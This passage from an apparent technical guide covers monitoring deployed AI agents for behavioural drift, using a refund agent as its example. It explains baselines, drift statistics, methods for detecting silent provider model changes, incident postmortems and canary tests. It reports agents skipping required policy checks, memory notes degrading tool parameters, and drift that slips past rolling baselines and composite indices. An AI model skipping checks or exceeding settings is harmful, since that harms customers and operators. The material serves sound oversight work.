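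Staff can use fields like these to answer only questions that someone thought of in advance. To investigate an unexpected pattern, they need the original messages and parameters. The retailer could keep those for a limited time in a separate store that few people are authorised to read, and put only a reference to them in the trace. Before companies turn on content capture, Wang advises them to write a policy that states where software may capture content, what to filter, where the content may go, how long to keep it and who can retrieve it.

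How long the retailer keeps records affects what monitoring can find. If it deletes everything after 14 days, it cannot detect a series of nine refunds spread over a month or compare May with March. Daily counts of tool calls contain hardly any personal data, so the retailer can keep them for years after deleting the conversations.

The retailer and the payment firm each see only part of a refund. To join their records, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol use W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing a trace's identifier along with each request. The trace identifier helps only if both firms store it and are willing to share their records. If they don't store it, a refund number can serve the same purpose.

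The provider's part is becoming easier to get, at least from one company. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send traces from its platform, including its managed agents, to the monitoring tools they already use.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is the recorded behaviour with which an operator compares present behaviour. Each of the usual choices has a characteristic weakness.

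| Baseline | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment tests | Available on the first day, often with known correct answers | Test tasks and simulated customers differ from real ones |
| First live runs | Real tasks and real tool data | Includes any fault that was present at launch |
| Rolling window | Follows seasons, new products and approved changes | Absorbs slow drift |
| Frozen anchor | Shows the total change since a known date | Keeps flagging approved changes until someone replaces it |
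| Separate baselines by task type | Separates a change in requests from a change in the agent | Rare tasks give few runs, and someone must sort the runs correctly |

Pre-deployment tests are useful for the first few days, when there is nothing else to compare with. They are a poor guide to normal use because simulated customers, like those in Naagarajan and Streif's study, can distort a monitor's results.

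Most operators then move to live data. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent, such as which tools it selects, which tasks it completes and how often it escalates to a person. This is sensible, but someone has to check that the agent was working properly in those weeks, since steady numbers alone don't prove it, as with Boston and colleagues' audit agent.

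AWS then recommends rolling updates to the baseline, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It argues that normal behaviour changes for legitimate reasons, so a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look abnormal. If the retailer decides in July that refunds under $20 no longer need a policy check, policy checks will fall as intended, but a comparison with March will raise an alarm every morning and staff will soon learn to ignore it.

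A rolling baseline has the opposite problem, because it can miss a gradual change. Suppose policy checks make up 25% of the agent's tool calls, and the share falls by one percentage point a week for ten weeks, to 15%. The retailer has set an alarm for any difference of more than three points. If it compares each week with the average of the previous four, the gap never exceeds 2.5 points and the alarm never goes off. Four weeks after the fall ends, the baseline has also fallen to 15%. Comparing each week with a frozen anchor of 25% would have raised the alarm in the fourth week.

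According to the AWS guidance, operators tend to miss gradual change that never crosses a threshold, and updates should preserve sensitivity to real anomalies. The guidance doesn't explain how a weekly rolling window would do this. Updating the window more slowly helps only when the drift is faster than the updates.

Keeping both the anchor and the rolling baseline solves most of this and takes little extra work once the data exist. If both comparisons raise an alarm, the behaviour has probably changed recently. If only the anchor comparison does, the change was gradual, or it happened some time ago and nobody dealt with it. If only the rolling comparison does, the agent may have returned to its earlier behaviour, for instance after a repair. Canary tasks, which are fixed tasks with a known good trajectory, can then help identify the cause.

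Someone should be responsible for the anchor. Whoever replaces it should record the reason and keep the old one, so that the total change since launch remains visible. If someone renews the anchor every month without examining the difference, it becomes a rolling baseline with a longer window.

Both kinds can still mislead if they combine different tasks. Say the refund agent checks the policy in 95% of refund requests and 5% of delivery questions. If 80% of its runs are refund requests and the rest are delivery questions, it checks the policy in 77% of all runs. In December, late parcels push delivery questions up to half of all runs, and the overall figure drops to 50%, although the agent treats each type of request as before. A rise in refund requests can also hide a real fall in how often the agent checks the policy when handling them.

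Bühler and colleagues provide some support for separate baselines. They scored the similarity of runs from 0 to 1, based on the proportions in which each run used particular commands, files and network hosts. With an OpenAI model, sets of three runs of the same task averaged 0.60, and sets that included runs of another task averaged 0.30. They chose the most dissimilar task for comparison, so the types of request within one shop would probably be harder to tell apart. The 0.60 also means that runs of an identical task with identical settings differed a good deal, and a monitor has to accept that much variation as normal.

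If the retailer uses a language model to sort conversations by type, a change in that model can shift every baseline at once. Sorting by the form or menu option the customer used is more stable, where one exists.

### One change, two statistics

Suppose that by autumn the refund agent's behaviour has changed much further than it had in May. The retailer compares one day's 5,000 tool calls with a frozen anchor from March. A common way to summarise such a difference is the population stability index, or PSI, which companies have long used to check whether the data going into a model still resemble earlier data. For each tool, the analyst subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum:

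PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The chi-squared test uses the same shares to measure how surprising the new counts would be if nothing had changed. For each tool, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected number of calls and divides the result by the expected number.

| Tool | March share | Autumn share | Contribution to PSI | Contribution to chi-squared |
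|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 40% | 42% | 0.0010 | 5 |
| Check policy | 25% | 15% | 0.0511 | 200 |
| Issue refund | 15% | 18% | 0.0055 | 30 |
| Send message | 15% | 21% | 0.0202 | 120 |
| Escalate to a person | 5% | 4% | 0.0022 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.080 | 365 |

Analysts conventionally treat a PSI below 0.1 as no important change, so this index would raise no alarm. Yet policy checks have fallen by 40%, from 1,250 a day to 750. The agent now issues 900 refunds a day, so at least 150 of them did not have their own policy check.

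The chi-squared test suggests the opposite. With five tools, chance alone would produce a total above about 9.5 only one time in twenty, so the total of 365 is very strong evidence of a change. This calculation treats the March shares as exactly known. If they also came from a single day of 5,000 calls, the total would be about 197, and the conclusion would be the same.

PSI measures effect size, or how large the change is, while the chi-squared test measures significance, or how confident the analyst can be that there is any change at all. Dividing the chi-squared value of 365 by the 5,000 calls gives 0.073, which is close to the PSI of 0.080, so both statistics reflect a change of about the same size. But chi-squared also increases in proportion to the number of calls. With only 100 calls, the same shares would give a chi-squared of 7.3, which would not be significant.

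With enough data, though, the test detects changes too small to matter. If policy checks fell from 25% to 23% and messages rose from 15% to 17%, 5,000 calls would give a chi-squared of about 21, well past the limit, but the PSI would be only 0.004. A retailer that raised an alarm for every statistically significant difference would have one after most sales events and public holidays.

Neither total accounts for which tool changed. A ten-point fall in policy checks adds the same amount to the PSI as a ten-point fall from the same level in a harmless extra message. The customary threshold of 0.1 was not designed for refunds, and lowering it to 0.05 would catch this case but also raise more false alarms. It is better to decide first which behaviour matters and how large a change would be unacceptable, then use the statistics to check that the change is real. Here the obvious measure is policy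 checks per refund, which halved, from 1.67 to 0.83.

The test also assumes that the 5,000 calls are independent, but they come from about 1,000 runs, and each call depends on the earlier ones in its run. If all five calls in a run behaved alike, the day would contain only about 1,000 independent observations, and chi-squared would fall to about 73. That is still decisive, but a weaker result could lose significance. Dependence can also make the test too slow to detect a change. When the agent follows a routine of one look-up, one policy check, one refund and one message, the shares vary less from day to day than the test assumes.

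The retailer can avoid much of the difficulty by counting runs instead of calls, for example by measuring the share of refund runs in which the agent paid without checking the policy. Runs can still be linked by shared memory, repeat customers or a faulty product that hundreds of people return in the same week. The retailer can roughly estimate normal variation by measuring how much the share changed from day to day during the baseline period. The number of runs it needs is decided as part of the monitoring schedule.

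### The Agent Stability Index

Some proposals combine many such measures into one score. The best known is the Agent Stability Index, which *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) introduced in January. It has twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; whether confidence matches accuracy |
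| Tool usage | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose; in what order; with what parameter values |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | How often agents agree; how many messages a handover takes; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of output; new kinds of error; how often people have to intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each of the four groups, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results. The first 20 interactions in a workflow form the baseline. After that, the monitor calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

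The way the index is calculated makes it insensitive to tool use. If the agent's choice of tools changed completely and that measure fell to 0 while the other eleven stayed at 1, the index would still be about 0.92. If all three tool measures fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which would still not raise an alarm because the rule requires a value below 0.75. The fall in policy checks therefore could not raise an alarm by itself.

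Up to five of the index's twelve measures can't be used for the refund agent anyway. Three measure coordination, and the agent works alone. Another requires the model's reasoning, which the retailer may not have access to, and the fifth compares confidence with accuracy, which the retailer can't do unless it has correct answers. Rath also designed the index for workflows with several agents and a median of 127 interactions. A refund run has about five tool calls, so it would be over before the baseline was complete. A deployer could pool runs, but 20 runs contain only about 100 calls. Even if these were independent, the measured share of policy checks could easily be anywhere from 17% to 33% when the true share was 25%.

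The paper reports that drift begins after a median of 73 interactions and cuts task success by 42%. Both figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, which Rath modelled on the characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. The simulated agents drift because of assumptions built into the simulation, so the results cannot show how often or how fast real agents drift. People often repeat the figures as if they described live agents. Rath says in the abstract that the work is a simulation, but later refers to "our data" and to observation windows of 18 months, which may have encouraged the confusion.

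The index first fell below 0.85 after 73 interactions, but the alarm rule uses a lower threshold of 0.75. Task success was 87.3% in workflows with a high index and 50.6% in those with a low one, which is 42% lower in relative terms. Some of that difference follows from how the index is defined, since it already includes errors and human interventions.

The individual measures are more useful than the total. An operator can choose the ones that suit its agent, such as the choice and order of tools, parameter values and the rate of human intervention, and set an alarm limit for each based on how much it varies in ordinary weeks. For the refund agent, policy checks per refund would have their own limit, so improvements in other measures could not hide a fall in checks.

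## Detecting drift when the configuration has not changed

Suppose policy checks per refund fall below their limit, but the retailer's settings log has no new entry. The retailer knows that the agent has changed but not why. The cause determines who can fix it, since the retailer can delete a misleading note from the agent's memory, but only the provider can repair a fault on its servers. The five main causes tend to leave different patterns in the traces.

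| Cause | Example for the refund agent | What the deployer would see |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model or the systems that serve it | New software on the provider's servers | A shift on one date across all kinds of request, sometimes in only a fraction of runs |
| An agent product's defaults change | A built-in instruction to be brief | A shift that starts with a new product version, while direct calls to the same model stay as they were |
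| A tool or its data changes | The payment firm returns "pending" where it used to return "complete" | New results for the same call; runs that don't use the tool stay normal |
| Memory accumulates | Notes about impatient customers | A gradual shift, strongest for customers with a long history |
| Requests change | More delivery questions, or longer conversations | Overall figures move, but runs of the same type and length behave as before |

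These patterns are only hints, because causes can overlap. *Evaluation Blindness* estimates that operators take between a day and several weeks to notice that a model's output has shifted without a visible update.

### Changes at the model provider

Public notices cover only some provider changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model providers on what they disclose after release. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. Eight kept a changelog, mostly for launches and prices. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

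None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. One rater assigned these scores, and a second person checked the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, not how often models change, so a deployer has to test to find that out.

The obvious test is to ask the model the same questions every day and score the answers. One public project did this for five models, four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method.

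### Log-probability tracking

Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the natural logarithms of the highest few. A probability of 82%, for example, has a log probability of about −0.20. Most changes to a model shift these numbers slightly, even when the model still writes the same words.

The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because a server processes each request alongside others and the next request may reach different hardware. The method therefore compares averages:

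1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and save the log probabilities of the leading candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this until there are equally many responses from an earlier and a later period.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period.
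5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens.

The result is the test statistic:

S = (1/n) × Σ |earlier average − later average|

Suppose there are only three tokens. Their averages were −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in the earlier period and are −0.35, −1.70 and −3.40 in the later one. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.10, so S is about 0.22.

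To judge whether 0.22 is unusual, the program mixes the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S. It does this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give an S of 0.22 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. Its overall AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test made of 100 algebra questions. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so its advantage in accuracy is modest, but hourly sampling would cost only about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

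Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model as offered by one of ten providers, every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

Even with this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. That is a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were in open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same because anyone can download and host them. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.

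The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed one. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

A deployer who copies the method should also keep a fixed baseline for comparison, since a provider that moved traffic to a new version over several weeks might never cause a large enough change from one day to the next to detect. A bigger obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

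### B3IT and near-tied outputs

Without log probabilities, a deployer can compare only the model's text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

A tie between two tokens is sensitive to small changes in the model when the temperature is low. The model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead ÷ temperature)), where "lead" is its score minus the other's. The table shows the effect of a small change to the model that adds 0.02 to that lead.

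| Starting position | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite: lead rises from 2.00 to 2.02 | 88.1% to 88.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Tie: lead rises from 0 to 0.02 | 50.0% to 50.5% | 50% to 88% |

Lowering the temperature completely hides the change when one token is clearly the most likely, but when two tokens are tied, it turns a change of half a percentage point in their probabilities into one of 38 points, which a handful of requests can reveal.

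The paper proves a general version of this for small changes. It measures how easy a change is to detect with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/T²) × hᵀJᵀΣJh

T is the temperature, h is the direction in which the model's parameters moved, J measures how strongly the parameters affect the token scores, and Σ measures how much the output varies from one request to the next. As T approaches zero, 1/T² grows without limit. If one token has the highest score, Σ shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, Σ stays at a fixed size and the ratio goes to infinity for almost any direction of change.

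Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers attribute them to rounding and small fluctuations between requests. B3IT finds ties by sending random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. B3IT then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to build a reference, and sends each one three times in later checks.

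The program compares the answers by adding up the absolute differences in each token's share and halving the total. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now produces only one, the result is 0.5. A single prompt isn't enough to show drift, because three draws from an even split will all match a quarter of the time. This would happen by chance on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

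B3IT detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog corroborates one of them, showing that on January 29 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The sample came from the cheapest endpoints, so the rate of change may not apply to the expensive models that run many agents.

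B3IT's prompts are specific to one model, and a deployer may have to find new ones after every change. A fixed set of prompts avoids this but needs more requests. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 800 short requests per check and compared the spread of answers over time. Their system detected a new model, new serving software and a lower-precision version of the same model at the next check. It needed 18 hourly checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

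### From a detected change to a harmful one

More sensitive tests detect more harmless changes. In December 2025 the system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Such a move might not affect refunds. A shift in the reply to the letter "x" is therefore only a reason for the retailer to test the agent itself.

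For that it needs a regression set, which is a fixed collection of requests with saved outcomes. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a simple measure:

D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

For the refund agent, the outcomes would be to pay, refuse or escalate. *RADE* describes D as a way to find requests that need inspection, since an update can also improve outcomes. D misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same, such as a refund of $80 instead of $40. The retailer therefore has to monitor refund amounts and policy checks separately from D.

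Agents are inconsistent even without an update, so the retailer should first measure how often outcomes change when it repeats the same requests. Suppose it ran 200 requests twice in March and got different outcomes for 12 of them. After an alarm in May, it runs them again and 30 outcomes differ from March, well above the original 12. Staff should read all 30, because nobody can tell which ones would have differed anyway. The retailer must save the March outcomes when it first runs the requests, since the old version may no longer be available in May.

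*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds explicit pass criteria, called "production contracts". The deployer writes rules such as "JSON outputs must be valid", and a compatibility gate blocks any update that breaks them. For refunds, a contract might require a policy check before every payment over $20. The gate can only block an update if the deployer controls when to adopt it. If the provider has already made the change, the retailer can use the same contracts to decide whether to switch to another model or have staff approve refunds until it is satisfied.

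Tests like these may also conflict with the provider's terms. Abraham and Bucknall interpret the terms of six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, either directly or through broad clauses about competing products. A retailer testing its own refund agent is an unlikely target of these restrictions, but it should check the contract before automating thousands of probes.

### When only some of the traffic changes

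Endpoint tests can miss a fault that affects a small share of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults on the company's servers in August and September 2025.

From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A deployer sending one probe an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days, and one odd response out of 24 would barely change that day's average. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

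Routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some customers had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other. A deployer in this position would learn more from the share of conversations with several faults than from the average fault rate across all requests.

Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. A deployer could have caught the stray characters with a few lines of code, and Anthropic has since added a test for them.

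Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Such recoveries still appear in an agent's trajectory, for example as a failed call followed by a corrected one, so retries per run might rise well before the success rate falls. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

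### Changes in a product's defaults

Because the quality problems in Claude Code in spring 2026 came from the product around the model, log-probability tracking or B3IT would have found nothing. Anthropic's postmortem gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Affected use |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default |
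| March 26 | An update should clear old reasoning once when a user returns to a session after more than an hour. A bug clears it on every later turn | Resumed sessions with the same two models |
| April 7 | Anthropic reverses the lower default | |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the bug | |
| April 16 | A new instruction limits text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
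| April 20 | Anthropic removes the instruction | |

Because each change affected different users on a different schedule, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started to investigate in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. The bug occurred only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made it harder to find. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set, which Anthropic ran only during the investigation, showed a 3% drop.

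Users meanwhile had to guess what had changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported speculation that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to save computing power. The company said it had changed the default reasoning level but denied that motive.

A deployer with good traces could have found more specific evidence:

- **Lower reasoning effort.** Reasoning tokens per run would probably have fallen in early March. Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box, which is little use to an automated process that nobody is watching.
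- **Lost reasoning.** Each time the product dropped earlier reasoning, it also lost the benefit of cached input. The share of cached tokens would have fallen from March 26, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones would have come close to identifying the bug.
- **Word limits.** The length of messages between tool calls would probably have dropped on April 16. Few deployers complete enough comparable tasks to notice a 3% fall in quality, but a cap of 25 words is easy to see in a chart.

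According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, examined 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first. The number of files an agent reads before its first edit is a useful measure because it can be counted without knowing the correct answers or having access to the model's reasoning.

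Her finding that reasoning had become shallower is less certain. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a change to the display had stopped the software from saving reasoning in local transcripts, which had probably affected her analysis. He added that a new mode, in which the model decides how long to reason, had been the default since February 9.

The simplest precaution is to save the product's version number with every run. In Claude Code, `claude --version` displays it, according to the changelog. Versions change often, and some updates affect what a monitor measures. For example, an update that Anthropic (2026) dated November 6 made Claude Code move certain tool calls into the background immediately. A monitor that tracks the timing and order of calls could report drift that day even though the agent was making the same choices.

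Operators also need to record which model handles each call. InfoQ also reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code routed tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expected, which users could see only in detailed logs.

### Changed tools, data and requests

The best way to detect a change in a tool is to test it without the model. Every morning, the retailer can call the look-up tool directly for a few test orders and compare the results with saved ones. If an order hasn't changed but the response has a new field or a different status word, the supplier has changed something. This test won't reveal bad data about other orders, so it also helps to track how often each tool returns an empty result or an unusual value in live runs.

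A small change, such as the payment firm returning "pending" instead of "complete", might lead the agent to call the refund tool again or tell customers that their refund has failed. Only runs with a refund would change, and they would change on the same day for both new and long-standing customers.

An agent's behaviour can change because the mix of requests shifts towards another type of task, which separate baselines for each type reveal, or because requests of the same type get longer. *Evaluation Blindness* lists longer inputs as a separate form of drift because they can systematically reduce the quality of a model's output. If customers begin to paste whole email threads into their refund requests, the agent may miss more details even though the model, tools and policy are the same. Grouping runs by input length as well as type would show that the agent still handles short requests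 as well as before.

### Accumulated memory

Memory is the only cause of drift that can arise from the agent's ordinary work, without anyone else changing anything. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* gives the clearest evidence that harmless notes in memory can affect unrelated actions.

Each of its 105 scenarios pairs a professional task with notes about the user's private life. The notes cover five traits: impatience, thrift, a preference for simplicity, risk tolerance and self-reliance. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The tool has a parameter for how thoroughly to check the data, and the notes can lead the agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

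The researchers ran each scenario five times under three conditions: without memory, with neutral notes, and with notes that reflected one of the traits. They counted how many critical parameters had worse values than in the runs without memory. In the paper's latest version, which covers eight models, the trait notes degraded 38% to 83% of critical parameters, depending on the model, while neutral notes degraded 5% to 12%.

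Those figures describe the worst case, because an automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to increase drift in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the version that produced the most.

Part of the effect also came from vocabulary that the notes shared with the tool. When the researchers swapped in notes about the same trait from other scenarios, which did not share that vocabulary, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. Matching words therefore don't fully explain the fault, but its size depends heavily on the model and the wording.

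Memory software can make it worse. The paper tested three widely used systems that automatically select what to store and retrieve. They often removed a note's context, so a remark about holidays could become a general preference for the cheapest option.

To find out whether real tools have vulnerable parameters, the researchers scanned 6,062 tools from 288 servers in a public registry. Their scanner, which uses a language model, flagged 608 of them (10%). They then tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools with the same worst-case process and produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one example, an agent creating a project on GitLab, a service for storing code, set health-related code to "public" instead of "private".

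The scanner is good at finding likely problems, but a tool it passes may still be vulnerable. If the rate of 3 in 50 holds for all 5,454 unflagged tools, about 330 of them are vulnerable, compared with about 510 of the flagged ones. The estimate for the unflagged tools is rough because it rests on only three cases. The experiments used copies of the tools' descriptions, so no live service was at risk.

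Neither defence the researchers tried was sufficient. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced the share of degraded parameters from 50% to 33%, far above the 7% with neutral notes. A filter that removed irrelevant notes worked perfectly on the original scenarios, where personal and professional matters were clearly separate, but on 50 harder cases it discarded 39% of the relevant notes and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

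The study compares conditions at one point in time and does not follow agents over months. It also tests parameter values within a single tool call, not whether memory affects which tools an agent chooses. It therefore suggests how the refund agent might come to set a bad parameter, but is weaker evidence that stored notes would make the agent skip the policy check.

If memory is the cause, the retailer should see more unusual parameters among customers with many stored notes than among new customers. Long-standing customers may differ in other ways, though, such as buying more expensive goods. Running the same request with and without the notes avoids that problem.

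### Finding the cause

Canary tasks, such as a request about a damaged lamp that qualifies for a refund, let the retailer change one condition at a time. They should use the same product version, account and route to the provider as live runs, but with test orders and a payment account that moves no real money. Some should pause for more than an hour partway through, because a canary that finishes in two minutes would not have triggered the bug in Claude Code.

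Before anything goes wrong, the retailer needs to save tool descriptions and responses from the baseline period. It can then work through the following steps after an alarm:

1. Run the canaries with a copy of the agent's current memory, including notes about some long-standing customers, to see whether they reproduce the change.
2. Run them again with memory cleared.
3. Keep memory cleared and replace the live tools with the recorded descriptions and responses.
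4. If the canaries behave normally throughout, compare live runs from before and after the change, matched by type of request and length.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries change with memory but are normal without it | Memory | Remove notes in groups until the behaviour returns to normal |
| Canaries change with memory cleared but are normal with recorded tool responses | A tool or its data | Compare live responses with the recorded ones |
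| Canaries still differ with memory cleared and recorded responses | The model or the agent product | Test the model's endpoint directly: a change there points to the provider, and no change points to the product |
| Canaries are normal, and matched live runs show no difference | Changed requests | Update the baselines for each type of request |
| Canaries are normal, but matched live runs still differ | Something the canaries don't reproduce, such as a fault in part of the traffic | Build new canaries from the affected runs |

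Telling drift from chance requires enough canary runs. In March the refund agent skipped the policy check in about 20 of 750 refunds a day, or 2.7%, and by May this had risen to 50, or 6.7%. At those rates, a set of 100 canary runs would have about three skipped checks in March and seven in May, a difference that could easily be chance. A set of 500 would have about 13 and 33, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

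Suppose the agent skips the policy check in 34 of the 500 canaries with memory and 33 with memory cleared, but only 14 with the recorded tool responses. Memory is then an unlikely cause, and the tools are the most likely one. Comparing the recorded responses with current ones might show that the look-up tool now returns the line "eligible for return: yes", which the agent treats as a substitute for checking the policy. The retailer could ask the supplier to remove the line, or change the refund tool so that it blocks any payment without a policy check.

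Recorded responses work only while the agent makes the calls that the retailer recorded. If a changed agent looks up a different order or adds a new parameter, the test software has no saved response to return. It should then stop and log the call instead of generating a substitute, because the unexpected call may show what has changed.

Results are harder to interpret when causes overlap. If clearing memory reduces skipped checks from 33 to 22, and also using recorded tool responses reduces them to 14, both memory and tools have probably contributed. The retailer should then also run the canaries with recorded responses and memory in place, since a stored note may do harm only when combined with a new tool result.

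## Detecting behaviour that appears only across a series of interactions

An agent can do harm without changing its behaviour. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $100 at a time, and one customer receives six refunds of $90 in three weeks, for a total of $540. The agent handles each request as it would have in March, so canary tasks and baseline comparisons show no change.

This is sequence-level behaviour, which no single interaction reveals. Which interactions a monitor has to link depends on how they are connected.

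| Connection | How earlier interactions affect later ones | Example | What the monitor has to link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one long run | Earlier mistakes and arguments stay in the conversation that the model reads | An agent works through 200 refund requests in one run and skips more checks towards the end | Steps, by their position in the run |
| Across runs | Memory, shared files or a returning customer carry something over | A stored note says that refunds bring good ratings | Runs, by customer, account, memory entry or file |
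| Between agents | One agent's output becomes another's input | A complaints agent describes a customer as "approved", and the refund agent pays without checking | Messages, by sender and by the message they answer |

### Is "emergent" just another word for accumulation?

These refunds are six payments of $90 that add up to $540. Some people call such patterns "emergent", but the word adds nothing here, because the agent has no memory of earlier payments and would have made the third even if it had never made the second.

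In other cases, earlier interactions change later ones through feedback. If the agent stores a note that a generous refund earned five stars, it may become more generous the following week. A limit on the total is enough to contain simple accumulation, but feedback can make the harmful behaviour speed up, so staff have to find and remove whatever started it. They can test for feedback by altering the history and repeating the later step.

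Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter definition, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. They call this synergistic information. For example, two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is whether their picks match. Knowing one pick doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both is enough to determine it.

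This definition makes claims of emergence testable, but it doesn't distinguish feedback from accumulation. If the outcome is the sum of the two picks, each pick alone provides half a bit of information about the outcome, while both together provide 1.5 bits, more than the 1 bit from adding their separate contributions. A simple total can therefore contain synergistic information even when neither agent influenced the other.

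Riedl and Rosas also describe tests for synergy, which is present when a group's current state predicts its future better than its members do separately. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) applied these tests to a game in which groups of ten agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. The groups passed the tests, and baselines without coordination did not explain the result. Synergy alone did not predict success, but groups did better when their members also worked towards the same goal.

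Emergence in this sense is not a fault, and measuring it fully is impractical with six or more parts. For everyday monitoring, the plain meaning of the word is more useful, because an operator who uses it will judge the series as well as each interaction.

### Errors and shifting goals in long runs

Rare mistakes add up over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about half of its 69-step runs will contain at least one mistake. In practice, one mistake can make the next more likely.

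In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running sum. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

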